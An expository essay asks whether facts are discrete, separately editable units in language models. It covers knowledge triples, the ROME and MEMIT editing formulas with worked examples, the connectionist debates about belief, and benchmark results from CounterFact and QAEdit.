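# Whether facts are discrete, separately editable units inside language models

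## Fact triples and what it would mean for a fact to be a separate unit

Knowledge editing means changing a language model's answers about one fact without retraining it. People do this because training is expensive, facts go out of date, and some of a model's answers were wrong from the start. Most editing methods take a single statement and calculate a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the model gives a new answer wherever that statement is relevant.

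*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting such edits and demonstrates it on GPT2-XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The original model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". After an edit with ROME, a method that rewrites part of one layer, the completion became "Germany". Ideally, the edit would change only the model's answers about Musk's birthplace, and not its answers about his companies or where other people were born.

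That aim rests on the assumption that the model contains a separate item for Musk's birthplace, which an editor can replace without changing neighbouring items. Databases are designed to work this way, but language models are not. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the model better at predicting the next word, and it doesn't reserve a place for any fact. A model might still end up with such places, or with something that behaves as if it had them, but we can only find out through experiments.

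### Where the triple comes from

Papers on model editing usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The format comes from knowledge graphs, databases in which each entity is a node and each fact is a labelled arrow between nodes. Wikidata, a public knowledge base, holds triples about millions of entities. Deleting one arrow from such a graph leaves the rest intact, so facts in a knowledge graph are separate units by construction.

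Triples came into language model research through testing. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues turned triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences and counted how often a model put the right object in the blank. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for edited models, queries models similarly. It uses one template per relation, with a gap for the subject, so "head of government" and "United Kingdom" together give "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" for the model to complete. A model that supplies the right name counts as having the triple. This shows only that the model produces the object when given the subject and relation in one particular wording, and does not establish whether its internal computation is structured like a triple.

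What counts as one fact depends partly on arbitrary choices by a database's editors about how to divide up information. To find facts that had really changed, Zhong and colleagues compared Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were only changes in how Wikidata recorded things, such as reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". They therefore selected by hand six relations where a changed triple was likely to mean a changed fact. There is no obvious reason why a model trained on ordinary text would divide information the same way Wikidata does.

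### From prompt to answer inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, can move information between token positions, for example from the position of "Musk" to the position of "in". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position by itself. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

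After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The token with the highest score is the most likely next one. Researchers can apply the same matrix after an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there.

Editing methods mostly work on the MLP, which computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}} \, f(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top} x).$$

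Here $x$ is the residual stream vector, which has $d$ numbers. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ maps it to a longer vector of $d_m$ numbers, one for each neuron of the MLP. The non-linear function $f$ turns these numbers into the neurons' activations, and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ maps the activations back to a vector of $d$ numbers.

Many researchers read this formula as a look-up, but Benz and colleagues point out that they do so in two ways. On the per-neuron reading, every neuron has a key, the input pattern it responds to, and a value, the vector it adds to the residual stream. A layer is then a list of $d_m$ slots. On the per-layer reading, which ROME uses, the key is the whole vector $f(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top} x)$ that enters the output matrix, and the value is the vector the matrix returns for it. Below, "key" and "value" have this per-layer sense and don't refer to the keys and values in attention.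 The choice of reading affects whether facts can be separate units. A fact could be stored in one slot on the per-neuron reading, but on the per-layer reading the matrix accepts infinitely many keys, so it has no separate slots, and a great many of its entries take part in every look-up.

### The editing task

Zhong and colleagues write an edit as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, which keeps the subject $s$ and relation $r$ but replaces the object $o$ with a new object $o^*$. Given a model $f$ and a prompt $t_r(s)$, formed by inserting $s$ into the template for $r$, the editor must produce a model $f^*$ for which $f^*(t_r(s)) = o^*$. Evaluators usually check the edited prompt, then rewordings of it ("The birthplace of Elon Musk is"), then facts that should have stayed the same ("Marie Curie was born in").

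The assumption of separate items is still part of the task's definition in 2026. Benz and colleagues describe the goal as finding new weights that encode the triple "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge", and they list four criteria. Specificity means that only the targeted fact changes, generality that the new fact survives rephrasing, and robustness that the model keeps its overall quality. The remaining criterion, locality, means that the edit should be "confined to a small subset of parameters". (Other papers often use "locality" for what Benz and colleagues call specificity.)

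Locality is the only criterion that concerns where the edit is made rather than how the model behaves afterwards. It could be desirable simply because small changes take less compute and storage. But it makes sense as a mark of a *good* edit mainly if the fact itself takes up few parameters, and the Musk example from the same paper gives some reason to doubt that. In the unedited model, South Africa first shows up at layer 39, where "Cape" is the eighth most likely token, and "South" becomes the most likely at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already the most likely token at layer 24. Benz and colleagues argue that if the edit had updated the model's information about Musk's birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. A single prompt on an old model is weak evidence, but the model seems to have reached the desired completion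 by a different process, even though the edit was local.

### Three senses of "separate"

The claim that facts are separate units can mean at least three things.

- **Separate storage:** the fact has its own identifiable place in the weights.
- **Separate readout:** an observer can decode the fact from the model's activations, the vectors it computes while running, or alter it there, independently of other facts.
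- **Separate change:** an editor can alter the model's answers on the fact without altering its answers on logically independent facts.

The words "logically independent" are needed because a good edit should often change other answers too. If an edit gives the United Kingdom a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change as well. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021) asked whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones. For the second question, they built pairs of logically neutral statements from Wikidata.

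Storage and readout correspond to an old distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent beliefs, which Chalmers (2025) applies to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A person has a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, while an occurrent judgment is one the person is making right now. In a network, the counterparts of dispositional beliefs would lie in the weights, and those of occurrent judgments in the activations. Chalmers also notes that anyone who believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and so has infinitely many dispositional beliefs. A finite set of weights could not store each one separately, so separate storage could be true only of a basic set of facts from which the model works out the rest.

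Readout has a weaker and a stronger form. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, may detect a fact that the model does not use. A stricter test is to change the activations and see how the output changes. Chalmers describes a network trained to play Othello, in which probes could tell whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the whole approach of matching internal states to beliefs too fragile and want to ground interpretability in behaviour. Of the three senses, only separate change concerns behaviour alone.

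The three are different properties, as a very small memory can illustrate. The memory has two weights, and it answers a question by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the question's key and adding the results. With the weights at (3, 1), a question with key (1, 1) gets the answer 3 + 1 = 4. Suppose an editor wants to change this answer to 6.

| Question | Key | Answer with weights (3, 1) | Answer with weights (4, 2) |
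|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| Second | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Third | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |

Both weights contribute to the answers to the first two questions, so neither answer has a weight of its own. Yet the editor can change the first answer without changing the second by adding 1 to each weight, so answers can be changed separately even when they aren't stored separately. The third answer is always the average of the other two, so no adjustment can change the first answer while holding both of the others fixed. The memory has to store three answers in only two dimensions. In neural networks, this kind of crowding is called superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap a little. The unwanted change from 3 to 4 is an example of interference.

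Conversely, a fact could have its own place in the model and still not be separately editable. A neuron might hold only the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but the model might also use that neuron when someone asks where the French parliament sits. Rewriting the neuron would then change both answers, even though a country's capital and its seat of parliament are logically independent (the Dutch capital is Amsterdam, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague).

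Being able to read a fact out of a model is also different from the model storing it. The colour of the tile on e4 can be read out of the Othello network, but the network computes it from the moves so far in the present game, and no weight stores it. Conversely, suppose one weight holds a person's year of birth, another holds the year of death, and the layer passes on only the difference. Each year is stored separately, but neither can be recovered from the age at death.

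### The question before language models

Philosophers were debating a version of this question well before anyone edited a language model. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaningful states that help cause other beliefs and behaviour. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

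Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People find this story coherent. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a belief about car keys requires a background of other beliefs, and that learning where the keys are may lead Henry to conclude that they are not in the ignition. But in the common-sense view, once that background is in place, a person can gain or lose one belief separately while the rest stay.

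In the common-sense view, each stored belief must also be able to affect a person's reasoning while another does not. For example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed at this time of year and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, so either belief would be enough to show that he is lying. We assume that there is a fact of the matter about which belief Clouseau actually used.

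Semantic networks, an older kind of memory model, represent each proposition as a node with links to its concepts, so one can remove a proposition without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a small neural network, Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have fins"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

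They argued that Network A stores the proposition that dogs have fur in no particular place, because many weights and hidden units take part in every answer and each weight helps to encode many propositions. The first eight input units carry the subject and the other eight the predicate, with "dogs" as 11000011 and "have fur" as 00001111. Each hidden unit therefore receives one contribution for "dogs" and another for "have fur", and none of the 64 connections into the hidden layer is specific to the pair. Adjusting a connection that "dogs" uses also affects every other sentence about dogs.

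They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to the added sentence. They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, it contains nothing that could be a belief in the ordinary sense, and beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. They did not claim that human memory does work this way.

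Network A is good evidence against separate storage but much weaker evidence against separate change. Networks A and B came from different training runs, and two runs can produce quite different weights even when they learn the same list. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether a small, calculated adjustment to Network A would have added the fact about eggs and kept the other 16 answers. Critics at the time complained that you can simply tell Henry where the keys are, while a network like this needs massive retraining to take in one new sentence. Editing methods are meant to let a network take in a new fact without that retraining.

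Ramsey and colleagues acknowledged a possible objection. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence alone, and a neural network might have a hidden code of the same sort. They conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. They were more dismissive of the idea that a belief is the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the hidden units. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas an activity pattern is gone as soon as the next input arrives. They required an enduring state that could act on its own, so, in present terms, separate readout was not enough.

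Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, disputed the inference from shared parts to shared activity. In their reconstruction, the argument depends on the premise that whenever the nodes and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation stored in them is active too. They offered a concrete network as a counterexample. The two-weight memory is not their network, but it also shows how the inference can fail. Its weights (3, 1) are the sum of 2 × (1, 1), which produces the first answer, and 1 × (1, −1), which produces the second. The first question uses both weights, but the second component contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the output.

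One can object that the discrete things in this example are directions and the distributed things are weights, so nothing is both at once. That seems right, but it seems to matter less for an editor than it did for the philosophers, because an editor can write along a direction as easily as into a single weight. Crowding does matter to an editor. The third question draws on both components (2 + 1 = 3), so the components no longer divide neatly among the questions.

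Egan (1995) offered another defense of belief in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, arguing that common sense places no substantive constraints on the architecture of the mind, so no discovery about networks could refute it. Chalmers likewise thinks that a system can have beliefs, or something close to them, without an architecture built around them. This may well be right about belief, but it doesn't help someone editing a model, who has to change something inside it and needs to know what else will change.

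A test that Budding (2025) takes from the philosopher Martin Davies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* is more useful for that purpose. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is. It might have memorised each prompt separately, or a single internal structure, a "causal common factor", might produce all of these answers. Intervening on such a structure should change all the answers about the tower's location together, without changing answers about where the Brandenburg Gate is. Davies doubted in 1990 that networks with distributed representations could pass this test, because the same word produces somewhat different activity in different contexts. Budding replies that language models at least represent similar inputs in similar ways. She reads the published results for ROME as preliminary evidence of common factors, because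 the edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. She adds that neither result was perfect, that superposition may blur the boundaries of a common factor, and that a common factor may extend over several layers.

Edits carry over to paraphrases, which suggests that differently worded prompts about one subject produce similar keys at the edited layer, so a single inserted value can serve them all. A successful edit does not show whether the old answer also came from that layer. In GPT2-XL, the new answer, "Germany", became the top prediction 15 layers before the first trace of the old answer, "South Africa", appeared in the unedited model.

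## How an editor writes one triple into the weights

The Musk edit used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and many later locate-then-edit methods reuse its central formula. Meng, Bau and colleagues built ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), partly to test their suspicion that MLPs in the middle layers of GPT models store facts about subjects. It would support this idea if a calculated change to one such MLP could install a chosen fact that held when the prompt was reworded, without changing facts about similar subjects.

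### The output matrix as a memory

ROME changes one matrix, the output matrix of a single MLP ($W_{\mathrm{down}}$ above, $W$ from here on). In GPT2-XL this matrix takes in a key of 6,400 numbers and returns a value of 1,600. ROME treats it as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Suppose that training gave the matrix a long list of pairs to learn, each consisting of a key and the value it should return. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the matrix should satisfy

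$$WK \approx V.$$

The match is only approximate because the list has far more pairs than each key has numbers, so no $W$ will generally fit every pair exactly. The best $W$ minimizes the total squared error and satisfies $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$.

Nobody has this list, and training doesn't produce one. The derivation assumes that $W$ is already the best fit to whatever the list contains. An editor doesn't need the list itself, because the final formula depends on it only through the product $C = KK^{\top}$, which describes how the keys are spread across directions.

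### Choosing the key and the value

To compute the key $k$, ROME runs the model on 20 short texts that end with the subject and differ only in the random words before it. It records the activations entering $W$ at the subject's last token (for Elon Musk, the last token of "Musk") and averages them. Averaging makes the edit less dependent on context. Without the random words, ROME's overall score on Meng and colleagues' main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1. They took the key from layer 18 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers because causal tracing, which restores internal vectors in a run with a garbled subject, had suggested that MLPs around that depth were important.

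The words "was born in" do not affect this key because they come after "Musk", and the activations at each token in a GPT model depend only on that token and earlier ones. The subject determines the key, and the relation and the new object affect only the value.

To find the value, ROME searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the right answer if the MLP returned it at the subject's last token. The search uses gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

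$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the $x_j$ are the random prefixes, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term is small when the model gives "Germany" a high probability. The second term penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without $z$ for the prompt $p'$, "Elon Musk is a", so that the model still describes Musk as a person and a businessman. The best $z$ found becomes the value $v$.

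No weight has changed yet. The search can produce any $v$ that leads to the right output, whether or not it resembles the vector the model would return for someone it had learned was born in Germany. This may be part of why "Germany" appeared so early in the edited model's layers.

### Solving for the new matrix

ROME now looks for a matrix $W'$ that fits the old list as well as possible while returning exactly $v$ for $k$:

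$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k = v.$$

This is a standard least-squares problem with one constraint. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{\top}$. The old matrix satisfied $WC = VK^{\top}$, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{\top}$. Hence

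$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

The vector $v - Wk$ is the difference between the target value and the one the matrix currently returns for $k$. The denominator scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly $v$ for $k$. The vector $C^{-1}k$ determines which other keys' outputs also change. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the update away from directions that many keys use and towards less used ones.

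Since $K$ is unknown, Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They sampled every token, not only names. The formula therefore protects directions that are common in ordinary text rather than a list of specific facts.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column times a row. This is a very simple kind of change, but it generally alters nearly all of the weight matrix's roughly ten million entries, each by a little.

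For any other key $k'$, the formula also tells us how far the returned value moves:

$$W'k' - Wk' = p\,(v - Wk), \qquad p = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) identify this coefficient $p$ as a measure of overlap. The edit leaves the value for $k'$ unchanged if $p = 0$ and moves it as much as the edited value if $p = 1$.

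### A worked example

In the two-weight memory, $W$ is the single row $(3, 1)$, so the answer for $k = (1, 1)$ is $Wk = 4$. If the new answer is $v = 6$, the gap $v - Wk$ is 2.

Suppose first that the memory's keys spread evenly in all directions, so that $C$ is the identity matrix. Then $C^{-1}k = (1, 1)$, the denominator is $1 + 1 = 2$, and $\Lambda = 2/2 = 1$. The formula adds 1 to each weight, as the editor did before. The overlap $p$ is 0 for the key $(1, -1)$ and $1/2$ for $(1, 0)$, so the answer for $(1, -1)$ stays the same and the answer for $(1, 0)$ moves by half the gap.

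Real keys don't spread evenly. If the three keys in the example are the whole list, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

because all three keys use the first weight and only two use the second. Now $C^{-1}k = (1/3, 1/2)$, the denominator is $5/6$, and $\Lambda = 2.4$. The weights become $(3.8, 2.2)$.

| Key | Answer before | After, with even spread | After, with the actual $C$ |
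|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |

The formula puts more of the change on the second weight, where a change disturbs less. This reduces the total squared disturbance to the other two answers from 1 to 0.8, but it changes the second answer, which the simpler update left alone. Ordinary orthogonality between two keys is therefore not quite enough to keep an edit to one fact from changing the other. The keys need to be orthogonal after a rescaling by $C$, and where they aren't, least squares will reduce accuracy on one fact if that preserves more accuracy on others.

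### Many edits over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the two methods share a goal, which is to store the new pairs while preserving the old ones. ROME makes the new pair a strict requirement. MEMIT only adds the errors on the new pairs to the total that it minimises, and this gives a formula for a whole batch:

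$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the wanted and current values. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over Wikipedia text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how heavily the old associations count. With a single edit, MEMIT changes the weights in the same direction as ROME but by a smaller amount, so the output doesn't fully reach the wanted value. In the two-weight memory, with the actual $C$ as $C_0$, the first answer would reach only about 4.9. Raising $\lambda$ preserves more of the old behaviour but weakens the edits. Meng and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

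MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the subject's last token after layer 8. Then it changes the layers in order, running the model again after each one because altering a layer changes the keys in the next. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter of what remains after that, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

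MEMIT therefore writes a batch of 10,000 facts into the same six matrices and spreads each fact across all six, so no fact has its own location. The method is meant to change each fact separately, which depends on the facts' keys pointing in different directions.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula uses the key as the address of a fact, although the key comes from the subject alone. This works only if a name produces nearly the same key wherever it appears and other names produce different keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests both conditions by comparing keys for reworded names, names in long contexts and pairs of different people. The value must also be able to encode a new birthplace without altering anything else about the person. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025)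 tests this by pairing each edit with another fact about the same subject.

An edit of this kind changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. A knowledge graph would store the fact as one link, which a query can follow in either direction.

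The formula also assumes that changing one or a few matrices is enough. Meng and colleagues went further and conjectured that any fact could equally well be stored in any of the middle MLPs. But a model might also reach the old answer through attention or through layers the editor didn't change, in which case the inserted value has to outweigh the old answer rather than replace it. Researchers can test the assumption by comparing the layers that causal tracing identifies with the layers where edits work best, or by looking for the old object inside an edited model.

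Finally, the edit leaves other facts largely unchanged only if their keys barely overlap with the edited fact's key, so that $p$ is close to zero. Hu and colleagues measure $p$ for many pairs of facts in several model families. AlphaEdit, a later method, tries to enforce this condition by restricting updates to directions in which a sample of existing keys has almost no component. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tests how long that protection lasts as edits accumulate.

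### The best case for separate facts

ROME passes simple tests, which we would not expect if these assumptions were badly wrong. The usual test is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues published along with ROME. Each record specifies a false fact to write into the model, so an editor cannot succeed merely by strengthening a fact the model had already partly learned. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It has two rewordings of the edited prompt ("Gazi University is headquartered in") and ten neighbour prompts about other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent.

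Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 of these records to test several editors on LLaMA-3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. In the table, fine-tuning means ordinary gradient training on the new fact, with a limit on how much the weights may change. MEND uses a second network, trained beforehand, to predict suitable weight changes.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
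| None | 9.2% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 97.7% | 7.0% |
| MEND | 100.0% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 98.9% | 77.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 94.6% | 80.9% |

Fine-tuning installs the new fact but badly damages the answers about similar subjects. ROME installs it just as reliably and loses only 8.6 points on those subjects. Some part of the model must be organised by subject well enough for a calculated change to alter the answers about Gazi University and leave those about the Red Crescent mostly unchanged.

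Free text from edited models supports this. After an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St. Peter's Basilica, combining the new location with existing information about Rome. After another edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT2-XL described him working with the physician Joseph Lister. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Other edits worked less well. When Meng and colleagues made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation turned the game into a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift", which the second term in the search for $v$ is meant to prevent.

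MEMIT gives similar evidence for large batches of edits. After making 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.5% on those neighbouring prompts for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, no better than chance.

### What CounterFact's scores measure

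A coin toss is the right baseline because CounterFact's scores only compare two probabilities. An edit passes if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". The model might still not produce "Glasgow", because a third city could be more likely than either. A neighbour passes if "Ankara" is still more likely than "Glasgow", so the test could miss an edit that made the model place the Red Crescent in Istanbul.

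Within that limit, the neighbour test is demanding. The neighbours share the edited fact's relation and old object, and Meng and colleagues chose them because their keys should lie close to the edited key. Randomly chosen facts had proved a poor measure of damage.

But every neighbour has a different subject from the edited fact. The test doesn't cover when Gazi University opened or who runs it, and those questions use the key that the edit has just rewritten. It also doesn't cover the neighbours' other relations. A good score is evidence that facts about different subjects can be changed separately, but it is little evidence about whether facts about the same subject can be.

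The rewordings are also an easier test than they seem, because they keep the subject's name, on which the key depends. High scores on them therefore show that later layers can find the new object in the inserted value when the question changes form, but not that the model stores the headquarters as a separate unit.

### Natural questions and free generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how well edits hold up when a model answers questions in the ordinary way. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A typical item is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 identified each question's subject, which locate-then-edit methods need, and reworded the question. Depending on the model, the edits supply correct answers to between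 10,213 and 12,715 questions that it had got wrong. This task is closer than CounterFact to what people want from an editor.

They applied six editors to three models, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each edit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, where earlier papers had reported around 96%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, managed only 1.2%. (For ROME they used a variant that corrects an inconsistency in how the original code computes keys.)

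The questions themselves explain only a little of the fall. Yang and colleagues found that ROME on Llama-3-8b succeeded on 98.7% of QAEdit and 99.9% of CounterFact when scored in the way usual for editing papers. Under ordinary question-answering conditions, it succeeded on 69.1% and 87.7%. The usual scoring helps the model in four ways: it gives the question without instructions, shows the model the correct answer so far at each step instead of its own output ("teacher forcing"), cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for each matching token. The stricter test adds instructions, lets the model write and stop by itself, and has another language model judge the whole answer.

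To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Their comparisons for ROME can be lined up in this order:

| Conditions | ROME's success |
|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% |
| Add task instructions | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% |
| Judge the whole answer instead of matching tokens | 78.3% |
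| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The last figure is lower than the 69.1% from the larger set of questions. The score drops most when the model is allowed to continue after the answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name over and over. Another edited model gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day, as the edit intended, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The objective ROME uses to find a value rewards the tokens of the new object but has no term for the text after them, which may explain some of these failures.

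The effect of the scoring method is clearest on reworded prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact with LLaMA-3 8B and found that the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of rewordings. Yang and colleagues used the same model and benchmark, but a slightly different version of ROME and a larger sample, and counted 49.1% of the answers to rewordings as correct. It seems that ROME nearly always makes the new object more likely than the old one, but that the model gives the new answer only about half the time.

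This is a serious problem for anyone using these methods, but it is weaker evidence that facts can't be changed separately. In Yang and colleagues' tests, single edits did little damage to answers to questions unrelated to the edited subject, though such answers are the easiest to preserve. The results are more direct evidence against the idea that ROME writes a fact in the same form as facts learned in training.

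When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model, the damage did spread. ROME's success on QAEdit fell to 0.1% in all three models, and the edited models scored at most 2.8% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but the edited Llama-3-8b still answered fewer than 30% of the 1,000 edited questions correctly.

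## Where a fact is stored and which layers recall it

ROME and MEMIT edit MLPs in the early and middle layers because earlier experiments seemed to show that these layers hold facts about subjects. The methods change a fact where it is stored only if those layers do hold it. Otherwise, they produce the new answer in some other way, and their success is little evidence of where facts are stored.

### The case for local storage

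In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed interpreting the MLP neuron by neuron. They found neurons that responded to fairly shallow input patterns, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". Others soon extended this idea from patterns to facts, as Niu, Liu and colleagues recount in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). Dai, Dong and colleagues claimed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) that a few "knowledge neurons", typically in the top layers, store a whole triple, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa).

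To find these neurons, researchers give every neuron a score for each prompt. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when they fix one neuron's activation at $a$ and let the rest of the model run as usual, and let $w$ be the neuron's normal activation. The score is

$$\alpha = w\int_0^1 P'(\gamma w)\,d\gamma = P(w) - P(0).$$

The integral adds up the effect of raising one neuron's activation from zero to its normal level. Since only that neuron varies, the integral equals how much the answer's probability would drop if the neuron were off.

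A neuron qualifies if it scores at least 20% of the highest score on a large enough share of the prompts for a fact. In the procedure that Niu and colleagues describe, that share starts at 70%, and the researchers then adjust it until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a product of the search. The score can also miss duplicated information. If either of two neurons could supply the answer, switching off just one has little effect, and both score low. Still, when Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

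Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, which compares three runs of the model. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the subject's tokens makes the model lose the answer. The restored run has the same noise, but the researchers copy one internal vector into it from the clean run. The tracing effect of that vector is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, vector restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}).$$

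*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the name reduces this to 0.1%. A vector that brings the probability back up must carry information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues found strong effects in middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token and in upper-layer attention at the prompt's last token. They concluded that the MLPs recall the fact and attention copies it to the output. But tracing measures what the activations carry, not what the weights contain, and a restored vector also reflects the work of all earlier layers. Researchers also usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, so a strong effect can be attributed only to the group, not to its middle layer.

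### From the subject's name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out a fuller account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. In their account, a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" leads to "Apple" in three steps:

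1. Early MLPs add information about Beats Music to the vector at the name's last token.
2. Information from "is owned by" moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses that information to extract "Apple" from the name's vector.

Some later accounts put another stage before these, in which early attention layers gather the pieces of a name at its last token.

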